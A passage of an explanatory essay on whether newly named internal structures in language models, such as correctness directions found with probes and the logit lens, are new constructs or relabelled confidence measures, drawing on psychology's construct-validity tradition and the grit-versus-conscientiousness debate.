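# When a newly named structure inside an AI model is really new, and when it is an old measure with a new name

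## What does it mean to give an old measure a new name?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Much of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers regularly report finding new structures in them, such as a truth direction or a special kind of attention head. Some of these structures are discoveries, but others are quantities that researchers could already compute and that already had a name. Psychologists have argued over the same problem for about a century, because they too can only infer traits and abilities from tests.

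Suppose a researcher asks a language model ten thousand trivia questions, records its internal activity at the end of each question, and notes which answers are wrong. She finds a direction in that activity, which is a fixed pattern of numbers that she can compare with any internal state. The comparison gives a score that predicts errors well, even on questions she had held back. She names it the error-awareness direction. Later, a colleague plots the scores against the probability the model gave to each of its answers, and the points fall almost on a line. Her predictions were good and she has nothing to retract, but anyone with access to the output probabilities could have made them.

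*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) comes close to giving an old measure a new name. The team read the internal states of six open models at the end of each question, before the model had produced any answer, and found a direction they named the "in-advance correctness direction". For Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted correctness on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.804. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The confidence the model stated when asked scored only 0.502. A classifier given only the question's text did better than the direction on trivia, at 0.852, but worse on questions about cities and notable people. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" were at the low extreme of the direction, and the team acknowledged that it could equally be read as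 a confidence direction. They did not compare it with the probabilities the models gave to their own answers, so it is still unknown whether the direction contains any information beyond those probabilities.

### Jangle and jingle

A construct is a property that researchers infer from measurements rather than observe directly, such as conscientiousness in a person or a truth direction in a model. A measure is a procedure that turns observations into a score for a construct. One construct can have several measures. In the invented case, the construct is the model's confidence, the output probability is one measure of it, and the researcher has built another without noticing that it measures the same construct.

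Her mistake is the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures capture different things because they have different names. The jingle fallacy is the reverse, assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. *Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) credits the psychologist Edward Thorndike with describing the jingle fallacy in 1904 and Truman Kelley with adding the jangle fallacy in 1927. According to the educational-testing newsletter Cognitively Speaking (2005), Kelley was the lead author of a school achievement test and was alarmed that the different names led people to treat achievement tests and intelligence tests as measures of independent things, even though the overlap between them was enormous.

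*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives an example of each error. The questionnaire statement "I finish whatever I begin" can measure both "grit" and "conscientiousness", and a reader who sees the two labels will suppose that there are two traits (jangle). "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything" both appear under the label "orderliness", though the first seems to concern spontaneity and the second tidiness (jingle). The psychologist Jack Block complained in 1995 that both errors "waste scientific time" (reproduced in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020).

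Interpretability has jingles too, such as "confidence". *Not One Belief* (2026) relates two earlier findings about it. In the first, models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens did track correctness. In the second, the direction behind stated confidence was nearly at right angles to a direction that predicts accuracy. In the trivia result above, the correctness direction beat the models' *stated* confidence in most comparisons. A reader told only that it "beats confidence" may wrongly conclude that it also beats the output probabilities.

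"J-space" is a newer jingle, a single name used for different things. According to the explainer *J-Space* (2026), the work that introduced the term used it for a restricted set of activations, those that can be formed by adding up a few word-linked vectors. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses "J-space vector" for the plain average of a model's activations over its response, so results about one do not carry over to the other.

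Hartman argues that psychologists have looked much harder for jangles (different words for one idea) than for jingles (one word for different ideas), partly because standard statistics detect redundancy well but mismatches of meaning badly. A field that only looks for duplicates will tend to merge things that deserve separate names. Both kinds of confusion are more likely where two fields meet. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found enough cases of both to add a list of correspondences between psychology and machine learning.

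### Directions, probes and lenses

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation, written $h$. After the last layer, the model rescales $h$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives one number $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

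A direction is a vector $w$ of the same length as $h$. To read an activation along it, a researcher takes the dot product $w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i$ and treats the result as the strength of some concept. The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used: average the activations for correctly answered questions, average those for incorrectly answered ones, and subtract. With $\mu$ as the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new activation is

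$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

For example, in two dimensions, if the correct average is $(4, 3)$ and the incorrect average is $(1, -1)$, then $w = (3, 4)$, its length is 5, and the midpoint is $(2.5, 1)$. A new activation $(4, 2)$ differs from the midpoint by $(1.5, 1)$ and scores $(4.5 + 4)/5 = 1.7$, so it falls on the correct side.

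A linear probe is a small classifier that also produces a direction, but it learns that direction by fitting it to the labels. In the usual version, logistic regression, the probe outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until those probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activation, but not that the model uses it.

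Activation magnitude is the length of the activation vector $h$, $\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$ (the term can also mean the size of a single unit's activation). The dot product of $h$ with a direction $w$ equals $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so a score can rise because $h$ points more nearly along $w$ or because $h$ is longer. A "concept direction" may therefore partly measure length, so it makes sense to include activation magnitude among the baselines, the existing and usually simpler measures that a new one is compared against, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does.

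The logit lens is an older instrument and needs no training. It applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and norm is the model's own final rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The author of *J-Space* tried it on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". In the lower of the layers shown, the top tokens were filler such as "been" and "not"; "spider" and "legs" surfaced after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29. (The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a variant that first maps the activation through its average effect on later outputs.) Because the rescaling removes nearly all information about overall length, the logit lens and activation magnitude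 pick up different things, and a new direction can duplicate one without duplicating the other.

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output probabilities, which are used to calculate the usual measures of output confidence. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses two of these measures, the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer and the entropy of the next-token distribution just before the answer, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Both are functions of last-layer activations, so the residual stream must contain information about confidence. We should therefore expect to find a direction there that carries some of this information, and be surprised if a direction predicts errors without carrying any of it.

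Three more tools come up often. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs build directly on decades of earlier work under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. In ablation, researchers remove a component from the activations, such as everything along $w$, to see how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of $w$ for the same purpose.

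### Four claims under one name

The name "error-awareness direction" could be used to make any of four claims. The direction might be a new way to measure a known quantity, or it might be a new quantity. It might also show that a known quantity has a new causal role, or support a new interpretation of a known quantity. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be true even if the other three are false.

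Suppose the direction's score correlates at 0.97 with the probability of the model's answer and adds nothing to that probability as a predictor of errors, and steering with the direction has no effect. The researcher has still built a new instrument. Her score is available at the end of the question, while the answer's probability is available only after the model has answered, so she could send hard questions elsewhere before the model answers them. In the trivia study, fitting the direction took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor once the activations had been collected, and applying it takes one projection. An accurate name for it would be "an early confidence reading".

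Now change the facts. Among answers to which the model gives the same probability, 0.9, the direction scores the wrong ones lower. Nothing happens when she ablates it, and she cannot say what it represents. Here she has a new quantity, since the direction separates cases that confidence leaves together, and so far she has nothing else. Psychologists call the extra prediction incremental validity. The evidence on real correctness directions is mixed:

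- Miglani and colleagues studied models that write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. In one of them a difference-in-means direction reached 0.842 against 0.838 for output entropy, on only 19 programming problems. In a conventional code model used for comparison the direction lost to log-probability, 0.677 to 0.703.
- *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports 0.693 for a direction computed from fifty labeled examples, substantially above its log-probability baseline.
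- Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, obtained 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, against 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, token confidence plus simple facts about the question predicted about as well as the internal states did. That points to plain question difficulty as a rival explanation, though not a complete one: between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe still ranked the right one higher 74% of the time.
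- Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, pooled many kinds of output-side information into one strong baseline, and internal states then added about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another.

The size of the gain seems to depend heavily on how good the researchers' baseline is. But internal states can hold information that the answer does not express. Laubrock found that probes could read whether a negated statement was true at or near maximum accuracy in every model he tested. Yet several models that had not gone through post-training (the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant) gave answers that did not reflect this.

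Steering along a direction can reveal a new causal role even when the direction is a poor copy of confidence. Suppose a direction predicts errors slightly worse than the output probability does and takes more work to compute, so nobody would want to use it as a measure. If steering along it makes the model reply "I don't know" to questions it used to attempt, and random directions of the same length have no such effect, the researcher has learned that something like confidence governs abstention. Correlation alone could not have shown this. *Not One Belief* describes a result of this kind in Gemma models, where steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

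A direction can predict an outcome well without playing such a role. When Miglani and colleagues pushed their model toward the "passing" side of the correctness direction, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.433 to 0.388. Pushing the other way lowered it to 0.298, while random directions left it at 0.429. Even a real effect can be hard to interpret. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that removing a failure-linked direction from a model answering medical questions lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with at most 2.0 for any of ten random directions. The model may need that direction to reason correctly, or the direction may merely share space with something the model needs, and the experiment fits both explanations.

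A researcher can also contribute a new interpretation of an old measure. Suppose everyone already records the output probability and knows that lowering it produces "I don't know". The direction then adds no new measurement or effect. But the researcher argues, with evidence from the training data, that the probability is low on these questions because they contain names that rarely appeared in that data, while her colleagues had blamed ambiguous wording. If she is right, she has explained an old quantity, which can be more valuable than finding a new one.

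Interpretation is also where a name can most easily go beyond the evidence, because a word like "awareness" asserts an interpretation before anyone has argued for it. The title of Kirin's paper has a coined term, "proto-introspection", but the fourth version defines it narrowly, as whatever a probe can read about how the reasoning will end. That version replaces the other coined terms with standard ones and states that nothing in the results shows the model itself using the information. Interpretations can be tested. Tracking uncertainty, for example, is different from tracking error, because a model can be confidently wrong, or rightly unsure about an ambiguous question. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained to predict how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning failed to separate wrong answers from right ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded.

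### When an auditor counts one reading twice

Suppose an auditor checks a model's answers with an alarm that goes off for 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and that one answer in ten is wrong. After one alarm, the chance that the answer is wrong is $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or 31%. If a second, independent alarm of the same quality also goes off, the chance rises to 64%. But if the first alarm is low output probability and the second is an "error-awareness direction" that tracks output probability, the second adds almost no information and the chance stays near 31%. An auditor who treats the two as independent because they have different names will therefore report about double the correct figure. Averaging the two readings hardly helps either. If their errors are equally large and correlate at $\rho$, the average is as informative as $2/(1+\rho)$ independent readings, which is 1.03 at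 $\rho = 0.95$.

False reassurance is probably the more dangerous error. If two measures both track the model's confidence, neither will flag the wrong answers that the model gives with high probability, which are the ones that most need checking. These answers often come from common misconceptions, and they will seem to have passed two separate checks.

The obvious remedy is to test whether the second reading improves prediction, and this goes wrong in at least two ways. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) examines a signal drawn from the weights with which certain models combine the outputs of their earlier layers. A probe on this signal predicted correctness better than the same probe on shuffled data, which by itself would look like a finding. It also predicted correctness worse than the model's confidence alone. (The test was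 not very sensitive: when the experimenters planted a small real effect, the probe recovered at best 59% of it, so the signal may yet have a little to add.)

Even a comparison with the model's confidence can mislead. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) took six image-recognition models and randomly redrew the labels "correct" and "incorrect", with probabilities that depended only on the model's confidence, so no second reading could add information. A small neural-network probe given a second reading still showed an improvement in 308 of 600 evaluations. A linear probe showed none in that experiment, but it can improve without new information in other cases. If errors depend on the square of confidence, giving a linear probe the square as a separate reading improves its predictions, however much data it has, even though the square can be calculated from the confidence.

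## What did psychology learn from testing its own new constructs?

Psychologists used to validate a test mainly by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome the tester already cared about. For example, an employer can compare aptitude test scores with later job performance. This does not work for anxiety or hostility, because nobody has a fully trustworthy criterion for them, and even a psychiatrist's rating is fallible. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out a procedure for such cases, called construct validation. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee on which Cronbach and Meehl had both served.

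### Where the demand for proof came from

Their main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough if X is used only to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The psychologist therefore looks for other evidence and finds that X correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, since a measure of ambition should have correlated with social class and vocational aims.

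Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predicted relations around a construct its nomological network (roughly, a network of laws). Some of the laws must involve things that people can observe. They accepted adding a construct to the network if it generates new predictions that observation confirms, or if it allows scientists to make the old predictions with fewer laws. A relabeled construct does neither, because scientists could already make all its predictions under the old name.

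A new measure can still prove better than the one it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. But the readings also fit other regularities better than touch did (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained them. Now, if a thermometer and a hand disagree, we trust the thermometer. So when a new measure disagrees with an established one, the new one isn't necessarily wrong.

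Psychologists can sometimes show that a test's name is wrong without collecting data. Cronbach and Meehl describe "empathy" tests in which a judge briefly observed someone and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how he perceives anybody, so the tests could not show that he had understood this particular person.

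*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made checking for duplicates a requirement of validation. Researchers had mostly validated tests by looking for agreement between measures. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test can also fail by correlating *too highly* with tests of other things. Anyone who proposes a construct means it to differ from existing ones, they argued, so validating it includes testing for those differences, which is called discriminant validity.

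Psychology's classic failure was a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. It had subtests on remembering names and faces, sense of humor, and recognizing mental states. If social intelligence were a separate ability, these three should have correlated more with one another than with subtests of "mental alertness". They correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, an average of 0.28, but their average correlation with three mental-alertness subtests was 0.36. The sense-of-humor subtest correlated more strongly with reading comprehension (0.48) than with either of the other social subtests.

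Two measures can also correlate highly because they share a method. In an animal study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as highly as repeated measurements of either one. But hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares several traits that are each measured in several ways, helps separate the influence of the trait from that of the method.

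A test could pass all this and still be useless to a clinician who already had the patient's file. In 1963 Lee Sechrest therefore proposed a further requirement, incremental validity. According to *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003), Sechrest wanted any test for practical use to improve on predictions from information that clinicians collect anyway, such as a brief case history or interview, and ideally on simpler and cheaper tests too. This is a much harder standard to meet than beating chance. Hunsley and Meyer add that without such evidence, developers of large questionnaires could keep rearranging the same items into new scales almost without end.

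In another case, a new scale proved useful even though its content overlapped heavily with that of an old one. A major personality questionnaire already had a scale for psychopathic traits when it gained one for antisocial practices. In samples of undergraduates, the new scale improved predictions of most outcomes, and the old scale improved predictions of several others. The psychologist who ran the comparison concluded that the two scales measured different facets of psychopathy, so overlap alone would have been a poor reason to discard either.

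Psychologists widely praised these requirements but often ignored them. A 1984 review of clinical assessment found only 32 studies of incremental validity that met its criteria, and many common measures had none. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice even now and that, as a result, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

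### Grit and conscientiousness

In 2007 Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced grit, which they defined as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals". Their questionnaire measured two facets, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest. Psychologists already studied conscientiousness, one of the five broad dimensions in the standard model of personality, which covers being organized, productive and responsible. As Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020) recount in *New wine in an old bottle?*, the 2007 paper described grit as an achievement aspect of conscientiousness but held that it was distinct because of its emphasis on stamina over years. Psychologists could test this claim of discriminant validity.

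According to the magazine Nautilus, much of the research behind grit's reputation never compared it with conscientiousness, its most obvious competitor. The wording of one result also exaggerated grit's effect. Duckworth and a co-author wrote in 2009 that cadets at the West Point military academy who scored one standard deviation above average in grit were "99% more likely" to complete summer training, but the 99% increase was in the *odds* of completion. If 95% of cadets finish, the odds are 19 to 1, and doubling them to 38 to 1 raises the completion rate to about 97.4%. Duckworth conceded the error to NPR for its report *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016), while noting that the tables in the paper were correct.

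The main test, *Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017), pooled 584 results from 88 independent samples, 66,807 people in all. After correction for measurement error, grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.84, so the two shared about 71% of their variance. Grit correlated with academic success at 0.18.

Credé and colleagues note that two earlier reviews had put the correlation between conscientiousness and academic performance at 0.21 and 0.23. If grit is related to performance only through its overlap with conscientiousness, we would expect it to correlate with performance at about $0.84 \times 0.22 = 0.18$, which is what they found. This is only a rough check because the figures come from separate reviews, but it suggests that overall grit adds little to what conscientiousness already predicts about performance.

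The team also questioned whether grit is one trait. Duckworth had argued that it is, using a statistical model in which a single higher trait underlies both facets. But that model fits any data exactly as well as a model with two correlated facets and no higher trait, so a good fit is no reason to prefer it. Duckworth and her co-authors have since accepted this.

Perseverance of effort, one part of grit, predicted academic performance even after Credé and colleagues controlled for conscientiousness, and they concluded that grit's usefulness may lie mainly in perseverance. Consistency of interest, the other part, was a significantly weaker predictor.

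Even perseverance, the part of grit that predicts achievement, may not be new. Schmidt and colleagues gave 1,244 people the grit questionnaire and a detailed conscientiousness questionnaire, then compared the facets. Perseverance was almost indistinguishable from productiveness, an existing facet of conscientiousness. Consistency did seem to contain something that conscientiousness lacked, but it predicts achievement poorly. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a broad conscientiousness score mixes productiveness with tidiness and reliability, and a purer measure of productiveness can improve on that mixture without being new. Whether perseverance adds anything therefore depends on whether it is compared with the whole trait or with its closest facet.

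In defense of grit, Duckworth told NPR that she would call it "a member of the conscientiousness family" that still has predictive power of its own. She also pointed to experiments in which teaching related attitudes and study techniques had worked. She accepted that grit's effects were small to medium, although in a 2013 TED talk she had singled out grit, and not IQ or social intelligence, as a significant predictor of success. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* gives some support to her claim that grit has predictive power of its own. Grit remained associated with income and with working overtime after the researchers had removed what it shared with conscientiousness. They considered this a hard test because their three conscientiousness questions concentrated on industriousness, the aspect closest to grit. However, what remained of grit hardly predicted career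 engagement, and the paper reports an anonymous reviewer's objection that a trait of long-term striving should predict it.

Others argue that the grit questionnaire measures perseverance but not passion, and that perseverance predicts performance well only in people who are also passionate about what they are doing. This may be true, but defending grit this way means accepting that the questionnaire doesn't measure it, and most of the evidence for grit came from that questionnaire.

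I think the critics have the stronger argument about overall grit. I'm much less sure that the research was wasted, because the dispute pushed psychologists to compare facets they had previously grouped together.

### Why duplicates keep appearing

Grit is one of many cases. Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) examine industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, in *Read my lips*. By one count, the number of constructs in that field has more than doubled since 2013. They use the term "construct proliferation" for the build-up of redundant constructs, and attribute it partly to weak testing and partly to rewards.

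Random measurement error lowers the correlation between two questionnaires, so two measures of the same thing can look like measures of different things. Because few studies are designed to account for every kind of error, poor measurement makes a new construct more likely to seem distinct from old ones. The first study of a construct may also leave out the old construct that it duplicates, as the early grit studies often did.

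A third reason, which Bowling's team takes partly from a 2016 guide by Shaffer, DeGeest and Li, is that researchers draw distinctions that the people answering do not. Three leadership questionnaires ask, respectively, whether a supervisor considers the ethical consequences of decisions, holds employees to high ethical standards, and sets an ethical example. An expert can explain how these differ, but an ordinary employee probably answers all three from one general impression of how ethical the boss is. Shaffer's team also objected to redundancy on the principle that simpler theories are better, since a duplicate construct adds complexity without explaining anything more.

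Psychologists gain more from introducing a construct than from showing that two constructs are the same. A paper that introduces a construct can collect hundreds or thousands of citations, which help its authors win promotion and raise the journal's standing. Someone who shows that two constructs are the same risks offending colleagues who have built careers on one of them, and the journal that published the original will seldom publish the correction. These incentives can produce duplicates even when everyone acts in good faith. Around the year 2000, separate teams introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining" within a few years of each other, possibly without knowing of each other's work. More than a decade after reviewers documented the overlap, researchers had done little to resolve it.

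Bowling and colleagues think that proliferation can be useful, because new constructs can direct attention to things researchers had missed. "Workplace ostracism", for example, led researchers to take passive mistreatment more seriously. Psychologists spent decades proposing overlapping traits such as "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence" and "self-control" before conscientiousness emerged and absorbed them. An immature field may need some duplication, but it becomes a problem if nobody merges the overlapping constructs.

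They propose a moratorium on new constructs in mature fields until journals adopt firm criteria. Authors would have to include a broad set of competing constructs, measure outcomes, collect data at two or more times, correct fully for measurement error and replicate the result in several datasets. The team also wants journals to publish replications and support adversarial collaborations, in which believers and doubters design a study together. A journal could promise in advance to publish the result, whatever it is. That seems to me the most useful suggestion, because it removes the penalty for finding that a new construct duplicates an old one.

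Islam, Schmidt and Chetta (2026), writing for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, doubt that a moratorium on new constructs can work, because nobody has the authority to enforce one. Constructs also come from consultants, software vendors and social media. "Quiet quitting" became popular through a TikTok video in 2022, and by 2023 researchers had published a scale to measure it, though it may be little more than the older idea of employee withdrawal. Islam and colleagues propose a shared online encyclopedia that would show how constructs correlate and link to the studies behind each comparison. They argue that people want new stories about current problems, so it is better to connect those stories to existing knowledge than to forbid them.

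They are right that a journal cannot stop a TikTok trend. But a moratorium could work inside the journals, and they themselves rank editors as the most powerful group among academics. The encyclopedia's weakness is that somebody has to run the comparisons before anyone can enter them, and that work would be as poorly rewarded as it is now.

### Mapping constructs with language models

Part of that work is finding possible duplicates, which is hard when a field has thousands of scales and each discipline has its own vocabulary. Wulff and Mata propose using language models, which can convert the text of a definition or questionnaire item into a vector so that texts with similar meanings are close together. With all constructs in the same vector space, researchers can search systematically for jangles and jingles. Wulff and Mata also suggest using models to draft clearer definitions, but they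 expect experts to deliberate over the results.

A map like this would be most useful for the problem of the missing competitor, because a team about to name a new trait could look up the most similar existing ones and include them in its first study. The map can't show whether two constructs are the same, since it compares the wording of questions and not people's answers. People may give the same answers to two differently worded questions, as the leadership example suggests, or different answers to two similarly worded ones.

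### What carries over to neural networks

Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning applies to AI models with very little change. A claimed direction for error awareness should come with a network of predictions, including what it should *not* correlate with. Naming it also implies that it differs from output confidence, which other researchers can check. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends the same approach for abilities such as reasoning. He considers it more practical here than in psychology, because it is easy to run many more tasks on the same model but difficult to test the same people on many different constructs.

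Interpretability researchers who have a model's weights can also read every activation directly, whereas psychologists have to infer anxiety from answers and behavior. Running the same prompt again gives the same values apart from tiny numerical differences, and an earlier test doesn't affect a later one because the model keeps no memory of it. A direction fitted to the activations is still an estimate, and a different sample of prompts would give a slightly different one.

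Intervening is also easier in AI models than in people. Cronbach and Meehl considered retesting people after an experimental intervention stronger evidence than retesting them after a period of uncontrolled experience. In one of their examples, patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on a maze test but not on conventional verbal tests, which the maze test's inventor took as evidence that it was the better measure of planning. Psychologists can't operate on people's brains just to compare two tests, but an interpretability researcher can ablate a direction in a model in minutes and restore it afterward.

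Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Anyone who read the grit items alongside older conscientiousness items could see the resemblance, but a direction has no wording to compare. Psychologists also have well-tested theories of how human abilities relate to one another. Freiesleben would start from those theories, partly because people will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, but he accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities.

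The largest difference is that psychologists compare people, while interpretability researchers usually compare prompts they chose themselves. The correlation of 0.84 that psychologists report between grit and conscientiousness is across people, but a correlation between two directions inside one model is usually across prompts. Suppose a researcher scores two directions on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 arithmetic problems. Within each set the two scores are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but both scores average 4 points higher on the arithmetic problems. Across all 2,000 prompts, the variance of each score is $1 + 4 = 5$ and the covariance is 4, so the correlation is $4/5 = 0.8$. On the trivia questions alone it is zero. The same two directions can therefore look like near-duplicates or unrelated, depending on which prompts she includes.

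Hunsley and Meyer relate a warning from 1973 that a test's incremental validity in one setting may not hold in another where the outcome is much more or less common. Psychologists can name a population, such as adults in Germany, and try to sample from it, but researchers testing an AI model have no obvious population of prompts. For a deployed model, the closest substitute is a sample of what users really ask, which changes as people find new uses for the model.

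## How can we tell whether two internal measures capture the same thing?

A single correlation between two measures is usually ambiguous, because a shared method can raise it and noise can lower it. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix helps separate these effects. It requires at least two concepts, each measured in at least two ways.

### A small matrix for a model

Suppose a researcher gives a model several hundred short statements and wants to read two things from a middle layer: whether the model treats a statement as true, and whether it treats the content as pleasant. She trains a linear probe for each concept. She also adds the words "This statement is" and uses the logit lens to see how much more probable "true" is than "false", and "good" than "bad". Each statement now has four scores, which she correlates in pairs (the values are invented):

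| | Truth, probe | Pleasantness, probe | Truth, lens | Pleasantness, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, probe | (0.85) | | | |
| Pleasantness, probe | 0.25 | (0.90) | | |
| Truth, lens | 0.62 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Pleasantness, lens | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities, the correlation of each score with a repeat of the same measurement. The correlations between a probe and a lens aimed at the same concept are 0.62 and 0.66. Campbell and Fiske call these the validity diagonal, and they should be high. The correlations between different concepts measured the same way, 0.25 and 0.35, should be lower. The correlations between scores that share neither concept nor method, 0.15 and 0.12, should be the lowest.

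Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The validity values must be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. Each validity value must exceed the values in its row and column that share neither concept nor method, so 0.62 must exceed 0.15 and 0.12. Each should also exceed the correlations between different concepts measured the same way, here 0.25 and 0.35. The concepts should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Two concepts are too few to test this last condition because a single relation doesn't form a pattern to compare.

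Suppose the two lens readings correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.35. The truth lens would then agree better with the pleasantness lens than with the truth probe, perhaps because both lens readings rise whenever the model leans toward affirmative words. If truth and pleasantness were the same construct, the truth probe would also correlate with the pleasantness lens at about 0.6. That correlation is the best place to look for a jangle, because a shared method can't explain a high value there.

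Real matrices are often much worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. The children's ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Someone who had only the ratings might have concluded that the four traits were nearly the same. Campbell and Fiske expected most research on individual differences to fail their third condition. The most they hoped for was evidence that measures of a trait share something specific to that trait, beyond what their methods share.

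Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, where reliability is agreement between the most similar methods available and validity is agreement between the most different. Agreement between two probes trained from different random seeds is close to the reliability end. A probe and a logit lens differ more, but they read the same activation. The lens reading also depends on a direction, because the logarithm of $p_{\text{true}}/p_{\text{false}}$ equals $z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}}$, which is the dot product of the rescaled activation with the difference between two rows of $W_U$. An oddity in the activation can therefore affect both scores. Asking the model whether the statement is true would give a more independent comparison.

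The researcher also has to decide what belongs to the concept and what belongs to the method. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the social-intelligence data, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, although the same correlations had counted against social intelligence. In a model, the researcher has to make this decision about the layer. If she claims that the model represents truth specifically at layer 15, the layer is part of her concept, and a similar reading at layer 20 counts against her claim. If she claims only that the model represents truth somewhere, the layer is part of the method, and the same reading supports her claim.

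### Where the noise comes from

Because random error lowers correlations, psychologists correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}}$$

If two scores correlate at 0.70 and their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, their correlation after correcting for measurement noise is $0.70/\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.94. The correction raises their estimated shared variance from about half to almost nine-tenths.

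The scores are noisy even though the same prompt always gives the same activations, because the researcher wants to know how the model treats a question and has measured only one wording of it. A paraphrase gives different activations and a different score. The probe's score also varies with the training sample, the random seed, and the choice among datasets with the same labels. A logit lens needs no training, but its score depends on the words she chooses, and "correct" against "incorrect" may rank the statements differently from "true" against "false".

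These sources of error call for different remedies. Mechanistic Validity (2026), an unsigned website that adapts tests from several sciences to claims about neural networks, borrows a method from psychology for measuring how much of the error comes from each source. More prompts will help if most of the error comes from the sample of prompts, but not if it comes from the random seed. Barez and colleagues recommend running a method from several seeds, checking which findings recur, and then varying the settings and paraphrasing the inputs. They want researchers to report the fragile findings along with the robust ones.

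When wording is the problem, the researcher can average over paraphrases. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Mechanistic Validity applies to sets of prompts, gives the reliability of an average of $n$ equally good measurements:

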